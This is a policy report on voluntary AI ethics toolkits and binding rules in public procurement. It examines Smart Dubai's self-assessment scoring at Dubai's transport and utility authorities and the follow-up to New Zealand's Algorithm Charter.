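# Voluntary AI Ethics Toolkits and Binding Regulation in the Public Sector

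## What are voluntary AI toolkits, and what makes a rule binding?

A voluntary AI toolkit is a set of principles, questionnaires, templates or contract clauses that an organisation may use when it builds, buys or runs an AI system, but that no law requires it to use. Governments write many of these toolkits, for their own staff and for the companies that sell to them. A binding rule can cover the same subjects, but it is part of a statute, regulation or contract, and someone outside the organisation can enforce it. Many instruments fall between the two.

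Purchasing matters because public bodies buy much of the AI they use. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Such a city can influence training data or error rates mostly through the vendor, the company that sells the system. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, an essay by the policy researcher Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, draws on a database of 634 non-binding AI programmes from 2001 to 2019. Only 44 of them contained the word "procurement", meaning the formal process by which a public body buys goods and services. Governments, alone or with partners, had written 88% of the statements about procurement.

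### The instruments

Principles are short statements of the values that AI should respect, such as fairness and transparency. The AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, are a standard example. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* (2025) reports more than 200 sets of principles and ethical frameworks worldwide. Few people object to fairness as a general value, but the difficulty comes when an official has to decide what it requires of a particular benefits system. *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of ethics frameworks, dates the main wave of high-level principles to 2016–2019 and describes a later shift towards practical tools.

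One such tool is the self-assessment, a questionnaire that an organisation uses to score its own system without outside checking. Smart Dubai (2019), the emirate's smart-city office, launched one alongside its ethics guidelines.

An impact assessment is an inquiry into whom a system may affect and how badly, ideally before anyone relies on it. With the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, federal departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With strong mitigation it drops to 45%, which is Level II and carries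 lighter duties. The department publishes the outcome, but it also does the scoring, and staff who do not know an answer are told to choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes a system look safer on the risk questions. In an audit, by contrast, an examiner independent of day-to-day management tests the evidence against a standard.

Vendor disclosure forms move the work to the seller. The AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments, has 23 open questions that a vendor answers about its system. Model contract clauses are pre-written terms that a buyer may add to an agreement. The European Commission issued a set for AI purchases in 2023 and revised it in 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. Public registers, such as those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, list the algorithms a government uses. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for entries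 in such a register.

Any obligation to use these documents comes from outside their text. Canadian federal departments, for example, must complete the impact assessment, while anyone else may reuse the same questionnaire under an open licence. Uruguay drew on the Canadian approach for its own guide.

### Degrees of bindingness

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an arrangement is along three dimensions, which international relations scholars worked out for treaties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision means that the rule defines the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each dimension runs from weak to strong and can vary independently. Hard law is high on all three, or at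 least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the wide middle range, where one or more of them is weaker.

Gutierrez uses a simpler test for AI, counting as soft law any initiative that creates substantive expectations about how people should design and deploy AI and that government does not directly enforce. The two definitions mostly cover the same documents. They differ on a treaty that binds states but has no court to enforce it, which Abbott and colleagues would place lower on the scale without calling it non-binding. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) discusses a rival view, that a rule either binds or does not. A judge probably has to think that way, but the graded view is more useful for explaining what a city purchasing office does day to day, because so many AI instruments bind in part.

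The graded version also shows why vagueness alone does not make a rule weak. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is imprecise, but courts have the authority to interpret it, and Abbott and colleagues rank such arrangements as virtually equal to fully precise law. A typical set of AI principles is just as vague and has no court to interpret it.

The least binding instrument is a guide that nobody has to read. One example is the *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*, which the City and County of San Francisco and three partner organisations wrote to help cities spot and reduce the risks of an algorithm. No one can enforce it, and a city that ignores it breaks no rule. The OECD's catalogue entry for the toolkit lists no use cases, but this is weak evidence of disuse because the catalogue relies on users to submit them.

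A signed charter also records who made the commitments and when. Under the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), an agency's chief executive, its chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for algorithms sign a page of commitments, including one to provide a channel for challenging decisions. Agencies rate their algorithms by the likelihood and impact of unintended harm, and the rating determines whether the charter "could", "should" or "must" apply. But the charter sets no penalty for ignoring a "must" and names no enforcer. An agency that signs and does nothing risks embarrassment if a journalist or an opposition politician notices.

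A policy mandate is a requirement that a government places on its own bodies by internal policy. Many mandates have neither a statute nor a penalty behind them, but Canada's is stronger. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a named senior official must complete and publish the impact assessment before a system goes into production. Systems at the highest impact level need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. Non-compliance can bring any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board considers appropriate. The directive therefore has real force, but the government enforces it on itself. A person wrongly refused a benefit by a system can use any appeal that exists against that decision, but the Board controls the sanctions for ignoring the directive.

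A contract term fully binds the parties who signed it, but no one else. If a vendor promises to report incidents and does not, the buyer can claim compensation or go to court. A voluntary model clause therefore becomes binding once the parties include it in a signed contract. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating over whether a vendor would cover the city "if we get sued for bias". Contracts also protect sellers. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

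A statute with penalties applies to companies and agencies whether or not they agreed to it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a US law that caps emissions of a pollutant. The cap is legally binding and numerical, and agencies and courts apply it. In AI, the most prominent case is the EU's AI Act. Public authorities enforce such laws, so protection does not depend on how hard a particular buyer bargained.

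This ranking does not measure results. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that it would still be possible to ask whether harder law increases compliance. Similarly, an AI statute can go unenforced, and staff can fully follow an AI guide that has no legal force.

### How a public body buys software

US federal rules of April 2025 divide an AI purchase into six phases, which, with minor changes, describe what most large public buyers do. The first two columns below follow the OECD's account of these phases. The last column adds points where ethical questions can arise.

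| Phase | What the buyer does | Where an ethics question can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying requirements | Describes the problem and lists likely risks | Does the task need AI at all? |
| Market research | Compares products and watches demonstrations | How did the vendor test the system, and on whose data? |
| Solicitation | Invites vendors to bid | A disclosure form goes out with the invitation |
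| Selection and award | Tests and evaluates the proposals, then agrees terms | The answers earn or lose points, and promises become contract terms |
| Contract administration | Monitors performance and new risks | Do error rates match what the vendor reported? |
| Close-out | Ends the contract and keeps access to its data | Should the record so far count against renewal? |

Governments usually make large purchases through a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out their needs and asks vendors for detailed offers. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each offer from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose about three vendors for a live demonstration. If a city attaches a disclosure form from a voluntary toolkit but no criterion covers the answers, a vendor can leave even an excellent form blank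 without losing points in this scoring.

Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. After harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. Cities often did not renegotiate afterwards, so renewal is one of the few times when a buyer has the leverage to ask again.

Many purchases skip most of these steps. City staff can buy cheap tools below a set price on a government purchasing card, without a competition. They can use free services, accept donated software, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to products the city already pays for. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by such routes, and so bypasses any form attached to an RFP. Their sample is small and leans towards large cities, so the balance elsewhere is uncertain, but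 these routes do not depend on a city's size. Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, in which IT staff examine a tool before a colleague acquires it, whatever it costs.

### Telling whether an instrument works

"Uptake" can mean almost anything, from a press release to a change in who receives a benefit. The evidence in the sections that follow falls into five levels:

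1. Adopted: an organisation has published, endorsed or signed the instrument.
2. Used: staff have applied it to at least one real system or purchase.
3. Procedure changed: the ordinary way of working is different, for example because every AI tool now goes through a review.
4. Decision changed: someone bought, rejected, altered or switched off a system because of it.
5. People affected: those on the receiving end of the system are better or worse off as a result.

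New Zealand's charter shows how much results can differ between levels. It did well at the first level, with 27 signatories by December 2021, more than half of the country's government departments. The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), for which consultants interviewed agencies and experts, found that some agencies had listed their algorithms and rated the risks (the second level) and that some had set up ethics committees (the third). The review's terms of reference excluded any evaluation of outcomes, so it could not assess the fifth level. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for adoption that never changes daily work.

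Causes are harder to establish at the higher levels. The consultants could not always tell whether an agency had changed its practice because of the charter or would have done so anyway, given the other data-ethics frameworks in circulation. The same problem arises at the fourth level in a case from the US cities. An IT director asked a vendor for basic information about a model's performance, was told it was "proprietary", and refused the purchase. This was clearly a changed decision, but the city had already made AI review compulsory, and its policy classed that answer as unacceptable. The refusal is therefore better evidence of the effect of a policy mandate than of a voluntary question.

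People often claim that voluntary toolkits create a shared language. Here that means that different organisations use the same term, mean the same thing by it, and do the same thing when it applies. Using the same term is the easiest of the three. New Zealand's agencies all signed a text about "algorithms" that deliberately gave no technical definition of the word, and many then struggled to decide which of their tools it covered. Agreeing on meaning is not enough either. A privacy specialist in one US city described asking vendors for a standard statistical measure of fit without knowing what value would be acceptable. Two cities could ask for that number, understand it identically, and still reach opposite decisions about the same product.

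The other claim is that toolkits produce procurement norms, expectations that hold even where no rule requires them. For this to be true, buyers have to ask the question voluntarily, and vendors have to prepare the answer in advance, for example by bringing a completed form to the first sales meeting. Vendors without an answer also have to lose something, such as points, time or the sale. This last condition is the hardest to meet. Johnson and colleagues found that in cities where AI reviewers had no say over the final purchase, many deals went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

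## How did Dubai's utility and transport authority use a voluntary toolkit?

Smart Dubai launched its Ethical AI Toolkit in January 2019. Two large public bodies adopted it, the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), which runs the emirate's roads, metro and buses, and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), which supplies its power and water. No law required them to use the toolkit, but both then wrote it into their internal rules.

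At the Smart Dubai launch, the office's director general, Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, argued that AI needed regulation but that the field was too immature for fixed rules, and that regulators still had to learn how to oversee the technology without stifling it. A year later Smart Dubai (2020) repeated the argument and added that common guidelines would "avoid having every entity set its own rules". It also hoped the guidelines would become a blueprint for legislation. Consistency between agencies was therefore an explicit aim, so it is fair to judge the toolkit by it.

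Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* describes the toolkit as a set of principles, a longer set of guidelines and a self-assessment. Its intended users include government bodies that buy or build AI and the companies that supply them. The principles fall under the headings of ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness, but the guidelines and self-assessment cover only ethics, which they divide into fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. Song's *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* lists respect for privacy under inclusiveness and safety under security. Neither has its own section in the self-assessment, so a high score is weak evidence of privacy or safety.

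### From questionnaire to percentage

A team first describes its system and classifies the decisions the system makes or supports. Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* lets the team class them as non-significant, significant or critical. The UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a national guide that draws on Dubai's, defines the two higher classes. A decision is significant if it could have a significant impact on at least one person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, such as making an employee redundant. Many small decisions can also be significant in aggregate, such as a popular website's choices of what to show each visitor. A critical decision has a very large impact or especially high stakes, such as a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence.

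A system's class determines which guidelines apply. The team classifies its own system, so a team that underrates the system's importance also has fewer questions to answer.

Next the team rates itself against each guideline that applies, choosing "full", "partial", "none" or "not applicable", and explains any "not applicable". It can also tick the mitigation measures it has taken and answer more detailed questions. Smart Dubai notes that these answers do not have to affect the rating directly, and the score depends only on the rating.

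In the tool's guidelines, "should" means highly recommended and "should consider" means moderately recommended. In the national guide, for example, organisations that use AI to inform significant decisions "should" give people a way to challenge a decision, and they "should consider" doing the same for non-significant ones.

The arithmetic, as Smart Dubai explains it, is short. A "full" rating earns 1 point, "partial" earns 0.7, and "none" and "not applicable" both earn 0. The tool multiplies each rating by the weight of its guideline, adds up the results and divides by the highest total the system could have reached:

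score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% "decent" and one from 50% to 70% moderate, and says a team scoring below 50% should do more before the project goes ahead. The results page also flags in red any applicable "should" guideline on which the team has taken no measures. According to a note, even a score of 100% means only that a system meets a minimum set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical.

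The scoring formula seems to keep "not applicable" items in the total, which looks like a design flaw. If it does, a team that correctly labels an item "not applicable" loses as many marks as a team that does nothing about it. A system that controls a gas turbine could then lose marks for failing to treat demographic groups equally.

Smart Dubai's explanation doesn't include numbers for the two weights, so the following example is invented. Twelve guidelines apply to a system. Eight are "should" items with a weight of 2, and four are "should consider" items with a weight of 1, so the maximum score is 20 points. Each of the four subjects has two "should" items and one "should consider" item.

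| What the team reports (invented example) | Points out of 20 | Score | Smart Dubai's label | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias testing (a "should" item), full marks elsewhere | 18 | 90% | Decent | 1 |
| Partial on three "should" items and one "should consider" item, full elsewhere | 17.9 | 89.5% | Decent | 0 |
| Nothing at all on fairness, full elsewhere | 15 | 75% | Decent | 2 |
| Partial on everything except one "should consider" item, which is full | 14.3 | 71.5% | Decent | 0 |
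| Partial on everything | 14 | 70% | Moderate | 0 |

The 90% in the first row depends little on the invented weights. If a "should" item had a weight of 3, the same system would score 89%. The length of the list matters more, because with three times as many items in the same proportions, skipping bias testing would leave a score of 97%. The third row holds for any weights, as long as each subject carries a quarter of the points.

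The 0.7 for partial compliance has a larger effect. A team that partially complies with everything scores exactly on the edge of "decent", and one small improvement takes it over. It also gets no alerts, because alerts appear only where a team has done nothing.

The alerts fix part of the problem. A team that skips bias testing sees a red box with the guideline's number, whatever percentage the team scores. But when the organisation publishes only the percentage, readers cannot see that the team skipped the testing.

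No outsider checks the answers. Smart Dubai states that the tool "will not be audited, checked or regulated during this time". It advises teams not to proceed with a system until it reaches a certain level of ethical performance, but nobody is responsible for stopping them. Canada's impact assessment also relies on departments to score themselves, but in Canada the score triggers duties. The national guide recommends external audits for critical decisions, yet the UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, a federal copy of the Dubai questionnaire, repeats the statement ruling out audits.

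Organizations usually score themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluating AI and found that 90 included self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party. Where independent checks existed, they took place at certification, not during development.

### The Roads and Transport Authority

By February 2020, Smart Dubai counted 18 use cases that had gone through the tool, 15 of them from the RTA. The other three came from Smart Dubai's AI Lab, which used the tool on every project it had under development. These three, which the lab built with other agencies, were a system to detect when emergency-room patients are getting worse, a school finder, and a risk engine for customs declarations.

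The RTA was the first government body to adopt the toolkit, and it made the tool compulsory for all its AI systems. This mandate counts as a changed procedure, the third of the five levels of evidence. It also complicates the claim that a voluntary tool spread by its own appeal, because all 18 use cases came either from a body that had ordered its staff to use the tool or from the office that wrote it.

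Smart Dubai reported that the tool helped the RTA find previously unnoticed ethical gaps. RTA staff also said they had learned more about transparency and accountability in AI systems. The claim about learning is easy to believe, since people can learn from looking for answers to a questionnaire. The claim about gaps would matter more, because finding and fixing a gap would count as a changed decision, the fourth level. But Smart Dubai named no gap or project, and did not report that the RTA had altered or dropped anything. Song's later case study repeats the claim in almost the same words and adds no example.

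Smart Dubai's *Ethical AI Toolkit Request for Information* (2020), a less polished document, gives better evidence that the questionnaire was finding problems. It invited companies, universities and other public bodies to propose tools that would "lower the 'red flags' raised by our self-assessment tool". For example, if a developer's answers showed that a system needed to be explained better to consumers, Smart Dubai wanted to offer a way to do so. It would probably not have sought such tools if every project had passed easily. The request also suggests that by 2020 the toolkit was better at identifying problems than at helping teams fix them.

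According to the same request, Dubai Police formally acknowledged adopting the toolkit, as did the RTA and DEWA. Without a count of the systems the police assessed, this is evidence for the first level only.

### The electricity and water authority

DEWA did more to make the toolkit part of its routine work. DEWA (2020) announced in June 2020 that it had adopted an AI Policy and Quality Procedure to standardise how it procures, develops and uses AI systems, in line with Smart Dubai's principles. DEWA and Smart Dubai also ran workshops for project managers and other staff. In July 2020, DEWA helped launch *AI Procurement in a Box*, the World Economic Forum's guide for public buyers.

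In November 2020 DEWA reported that it had applied the toolkit to 13 use cases. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit* gives an average score of 89.95%. The version DEWA (2020) published on its own site on 18 November mentions the same 13 use cases but not the average.

Both versions describe a minimum score that a project must reach before DEWA considers it successful. A project below the minimum gets a closer inspection to find and fix the problem. DEWA planned to apply the tool to current projects, recently finished ones and all new ones. The inspection adds to Smart Dubai's design because a low score now has a consequence, and someone outside the project team presumably carries it out. However, neither announcement gives the minimum, the number of projects that fell below it, or the result of any inspection.

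The average is hard to interpret on its own. In the invented example, a system with no bias testing scores 90%, and a system with four partly finished items scores within half a point of that. An average also hides the spread. If twelve projects scored 92% and one scored 65%, the mean would still be about 90%, although the last project would fall outside Smart Dubai's "decent" range. The people who scored the projects worked for the organisation that was to announce the result, so they had good reason to score generously.

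Most of DEWA's 13 use cases concern equipment: forecasting load and solar output, inspecting solar panels, finding leaks in water pipes, controlling gas turbines and ranking which parts of the network are most critical. Questions about fairness to individuals barely apply to these. A few others involve customers more directly. The Rammas chatbot answers their enquiries, and the tamper-detection system could presumably lead to an accusation against a household. A score for the tamper-detection system, with its alerts, would be far more informative than the average of all 13.

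Smart Dubai meant teams to use the questionnaire from the first idea onwards, but DEWA introduced Rammas in 2017, two years before the toolkit existed. The questionnaire could therefore prompt repairs to the service but came too late to shape its original design.

The Quality Procedure is the most interesting part of the case for public purchasing because it covers buying as well as building, so a utility can score a system it buys much as it would score its own. The national guide treats any body that uses AI in its operations as an "operator" with responsibilities, whether it developed the system or procured it. But the operator will often need the vendor to answer the questions about training data and bias testing. The guide's only advice on monitoring after purchase is that operators "should consider" working with their vendors. DEWA's announcements do not report that a vendor had to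 complete the assessment, changed a product because of it, or lost a sale. The evidence therefore shows that a buyer changed its written procedure, which is one of the things a procurement norm needs, but not that sellers responded.

The two authorities may not have ended up with a common standard, although they used the same questionnaire and scale, which is more than most agencies in other cities share. DEWA set its own pass mark on top of Smart Dubai's 50% and 70% thresholds. If that mark was 80%, a project scoring 75% would have been "decent" to Smart Dubai but failed at DEWA. Smart Dubai planned to collect data from users and eventually offer benchmarks, which would have made the percentages more comparable, provided that different teams judged "partial" in the same way.

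### Who has evaluated the toolkit?

Nearly all of this comes from the organisations involved. Even the fullest account is by Song, who worked for the Dubai Digital Authority, the successor to Smart Dubai and owner of the toolkit. Song's account repeats the 2020 figures and adds no later ones, although it covers national guides published in 2023. It also wrongly describes the self-assessment as a test of "AI readiness" in data, technology and organisation, whereas the questionnaire Smart Dubai published covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.

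United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a United Nations initiative, published the case study. Its conclusion credits the principles with better transparency, accountability and ethical decision-making, "leading to more responsible and beneficial AI systems". Those would be effects at the fourth and fifth levels, but the study's evidence consists of adoption counts, web traffic (17,178 visits to the guideline pages in the first year) and a description of the advisory board. This evidence cannot show that a system became fairer or that a resident of Dubai got a better decision.

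Outside researchers have mostly catalogued the toolkit. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) lists Smart Dubai's guidelines in a table of frameworks beside those of Canada, Singapore and the UK's data protection regulator. The table does not measure their effect. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) compares the national AI strategies of Kuwait and the UAE. It finds that both refer often to fairness, transparency and accountability but have no enforceable mechanism behind these principles, such as compulsory audits, outside oversight or fines. Its criticism concerns the national strategies, but Smart Dubai's tool has the same gap. No independent evaluation of the toolkit's effect on particular systems appears to exist.

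### What DEWA's certificate certifies

DEWA later sought outside assessment, which the toolkit did not provide. In December 2024, DEWA (2024) announced that it was the first government entity in the UAE to obtain "ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020 certification" for trustworthiness in AI. QS Zurich, a Swiss-based company, carried out the assessment, which included two virtual assistants, Rammas for You and Rammas for Work, and two robots.

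The "TR" in ISO/IEC TR 24028 stands for technical report. ISO and its sister body IEC publish some documents as standards with requirements that an examiner can check one by one, but a technical report is for information. TR 24028 surveys ways to build trust in AI systems, common threats to them and possible remedies, and it expressly leaves the specification of levels of trustworthiness out of its scope. An organisation can learn from the report and hire a company to compare its systems with the topics it covers. But "certified to TR 24028" cannot mean, as the phrase normally suggests, that the systems met a set of requirements, because the report contains none.

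QS Zurich may still have done careful work, but DEWA's announcement leaves out the useful part, its criteria and findings. The certificate shows only that an outside company looked at four named systems and was satisfied.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more suitable for this purpose. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI, and auditors can certify organisations against them. Another Dubai agency, Dubai Culture, has based its policy on the standard. Its *ISO 42001 AI policy* commits the agency to assess the risks of its AI systems and to set and periodically measure goals for managing them. A certificate would still be better evidence of how an organisation is run than of whether a given chatbot is accurate.

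Rammas was among the 13 use cases of 2020, but DEWA has run it on generative AI, with support from ChatGPT, since April 2023. It had answered more than 10 million enquiries by the end of November 2024. From a 2020 self-assessment, a customer would learn almost nothing about the newer version, which can generate wrong answers that no one wrote in advance. Any one-time score has this weakness, whoever gives it.

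### The toolkit after 2020

Smart Dubai expected the toolkit to become outdated. In early 2019, an adviser to the office wondered in *AI ethics and Dubai* (Collinge, 2019) whether anyone there would still be "fixating on" it in three years, and whether other policy instruments might work better. By 2021 the successor office, Digital Dubai, was looking beyond self-assessment. *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* announced its plans for three trials of AI assurance, meaning tools and services that give third parties trustworthy information about how a system performs on matters such as fairness and safety. The trials were to go "further than our existing toolkit", and the office called audits integral to the digital economy it wanted. It had also planned training for government decision-makers, because companies often could not turn principles into concrete actions.

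In 2019 the office promised that nobody would audit the scores, but by 2021 it regarded audits as necessary. Running the tool may have contributed to this change, but the European Commission had also just proposed its AI regulation, which the article mentions. Digital Dubai did not say that weak self-assessments had prompted the plan.

The licence note on the self-assessment page names Digital Dubai as the owner, so the office kept the tool available after changing its name. Dubai Culture's policy lists "the AI Ethics Guidelines" among the laws, policies and regulations the agency will adhere to. If these are the Dubai or national guidelines, this internal policy gives a document issued as non-mandatory the same status as binding rules.

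Recent government announcements, however, focus on other documents. In April 2025 Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) introduced an AI Policy for Government Entities. The policy sets one governance framework for all departments, based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Of the four subjects in the 2019 questionnaire, only explainability appears by name among these principles, and the announcement does not mention the toolkit. A year later Digital Dubai issued an integration framework that sorts government uses of AI into four areas, from internal operations to information for the public. Annahar's *Dubai launches unified AI integration framework to connect government services* (2026) reports that the framework stresses data quality and adherence to "ethical and regulatory frameworks",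 but does not mention the toolkit either.

TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026) counts more than 90 AI applications in use across 20 Dubai government entities. Reported uses of the toolkit total only 31, made up of the 18 reported in February 2020 and DEWA's 13. These figures can't be combined into an adoption rate, because they come from different years and some of the older projects may have ended. But no updated count of assessments has appeared in six years of further deployment, which makes it hard to believe that scoring became routine across the city. Dubai Media Office's *DFF and IBM global study shows UAE ahead of peers*, based on research by the Dubai Future Foundation and IBM, similarly reports that 13% of UAE organisations apply comprehensive AI governance frameworks to all their AI initiatives.

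In December 2026 the UAE government issued a binding federal decree-law requiring people to review the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI systems generate. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that the law also bars AI systems from taking over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities. According to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026), it applies to federal entities. The RTA and DEWA belong to the emirate of Dubai, so the law apparently does not cover them, and their use of AI remains subject to Dubai's own policies and whatever procedures they have set for themselves.

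## Do agencies that sign up to voluntary commitments change what they do?

New Zealand is the best case to examine because outsiders have checked on its Algorithm Charter more than once. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, launched the charter in July 2020 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review its first year. An international monitoring body later examined the follow-up, as did a university researcher in 2026. In Dubai, by contrast, nearly all the evidence came from the organisations that ran the toolkit.

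### The charter after one year

The consultants held 25 interviews in 2021, 15 with officials from 14 agencies and 10 with outside experts. They chose the 14 agencies because these were the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also sent questionnaires to other agencies and read internal documents. Support for the charter was almost universal, although one expert criticised its vague wording and lack of accountability.

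That support is less impressive because the charter had required very little work from the agencies. Hardly any reported a significant compliance burden. None said that the charter had stifled innovation, which the consultants attributed partly to many agencies having only just started. One agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had refused to sign, mainly because it feared it lacked the resources to keep the commitments. The New Zealand Government review suggests that this agency may have overestimated the work but was better placed than most to judge it. Signing may have been easiest for agencies that read the commitments loosely.

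Most signatories had nevertheless changed something. The table sorts the main changes by how firmly the consultants attributed them to the charter, and gives the level of evidence for each.

| What agencies reported | Link to the charter | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing lists of their algorithms online | Strong: in most cases the practice was new and depended on the charter | Procedure changed |
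| New risk policies, ethics committees and staff, and stocktakes of existing algorithms | Partial: the charter had at least some influence | Procedure changed |
| Asking vendors harder questions about bias and how a model reaches its results | Strong in some agencies, which described it as a response to the charter | Procedure changed |
| Choosing a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one | Strong in some agencies, which wanted to meet the commitment on human oversight | Decision changed |
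| Consulting expert groups of Māori, the country's indigenous people | Weak: most agencies already did this | Procedure in place before |

The fourth row has the only clear case of a changed decision. It is a good one because the agencies gave up some accuracy to keep a promise that nobody could enforce. But the consultants did not name the agencies or the models. It is also unclear whether the public benefited. If a simpler model makes more mistakes about who needs help, some people may be worse off, unless staff catch those mistakes more easily. Answering that would have required an evaluation of outcomes, which the terms of reference ruled out because the charter was considered too new.

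The third row matters most for public purchasing because it shows that buyers asked questions no rule required. It doesn't show how vendors replied or whether any lost a sale because of a bad reply.

Other frameworks were also in circulation, so the consultants credited the charter with partial influence on most of the changes. New Zealand's next national plan for open government left out this caveat, which made the evidence look much stronger than it was. The plan cited the review as showing that the charter had been influential in changing practice, and listed the new committees, roles and policies "as a result of the Charter". The text appears in *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, an entry in the records of the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make and report on transparency commitments.

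Agencies left more undone than they changed. Their most substantial response was to carry out stocktakes and risk ratings, and few had gone on to do anything about a specific algorithm. Most had yet to tackle bias, which many lacked the expertise to measure. Some officials said the risk matrix, the grid on which agencies rated their own algorithms, was easy to "game", and others thought that another agency had underrated one of its key algorithms. Agencies worked largely alone, with no oversight body to advise them or hear complaints. The interviews with experts showed that people had little recourse against decisions informed by an algorithm.

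The terms of reference also excluded the charter's voluntary nature, so the consultants could not properly ask whether a compulsory charter would have achieved more. They still thought some greater enforcement might be necessary to keep public support, and they passed on a proposal for non-binding audits modelled on the national archive's five-yearly audits of record keeping.

### What happened to the recommendations

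In September 2022, nine months after the review, RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported that the government still had no action plan for the findings. RNZ, the public broadcaster, learned this through a freedom of information request.

A plan from December 2023 has three phases, according to data.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's data site. The first covers guidance and tools, the second public engagement, and the third oversight. The wording is less firm for the third phase than for the first. Work in the first phase "includes" an impact assessment and a network of practitioners, while the third "may include" audits, an oversight body and a public register of algorithms.

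The tools were released at the same time as the plan. An agency first answers a short threshold questionnaire, which determines whether a system needs a full algorithm impact assessment. A privacy consultancy that compared the assessment with fourteen other frameworks from New Zealand and Australia praised its strengths, and the OECD added it to its catalogue. However, the Open Government Partnership's *New Zealand Results Report 2022–2024* (2025), written by an independent monitor, states that Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published a completed assessment by June 2025, although the guidance recommends publication for higher-risk algorithms. Agencies may have completed some privately, but in eighteen months the framework, whose first commitment is transparency, had produced no known public example.

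The same monitor rated the early results "moderate". That rating rests mostly on what Stats NZ supplied, namely the new tools, the plan and five meetings of the practitioners' network between June 2023 and July 2024, rather than on changes in what agencies did. The monitor also reported that a lack of resources had held the work back. A new government had taken office in November 2023 and cut spending.

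Johniel Bocacao, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, has made the most complete check so far. Bocacao's master's thesis, *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (2026), argues that existing law is adequate in principle and that the main problem is putting it into practice, because the guidance is scattered across many documents. A related whitepaper, *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, sorts the review's suggestions into seven groups and tracks what became of each. Taylor Fry had scored every suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease. The table below lists those scores alongside Bocacao's findings for the main suggestion in each group.

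| Suggestion from the 2021 review | Importance | Ease | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for sharing experience | 5 | 4 | Done, meets quarterly |
| Better tools for assessing risk | 3 | 3 | Done in December 2023 |
| Technical guidance on measuring bias | 5 | 2 | Partial, through a ministry's guide that dates from 2021 |
| Guidance on partnership with Māori | 4 | 2 | Partial, through a model that an independent Māori organisation wrote |
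| New ways for citizens to take part | 4 | 2 | No public progress |
| Annual public register of algorithms | 4 | 2 | No public progress, promised by 2027 |
| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | No public progress |

The consultants had rated the two completed items the easiest. Difficult reforms take longer, and five years is not long for setting up a new public body. But neither completed item requires anything of an agency that doesn't want to take part. A register or an oversight body would have let outsiders see which agencies were lagging.

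In December 2025, Bocacao also searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm". Only the Ministry of Justice had an agency-wide list that it had compiled and published itself. Such a search can miss pages, and agencies release some assessments in response to information requests. Still, published lists were the change that the 2021 review had linked most firmly to the charter, and the search found only one remaining. The number of signatories had meanwhile grown from 27 to 29.

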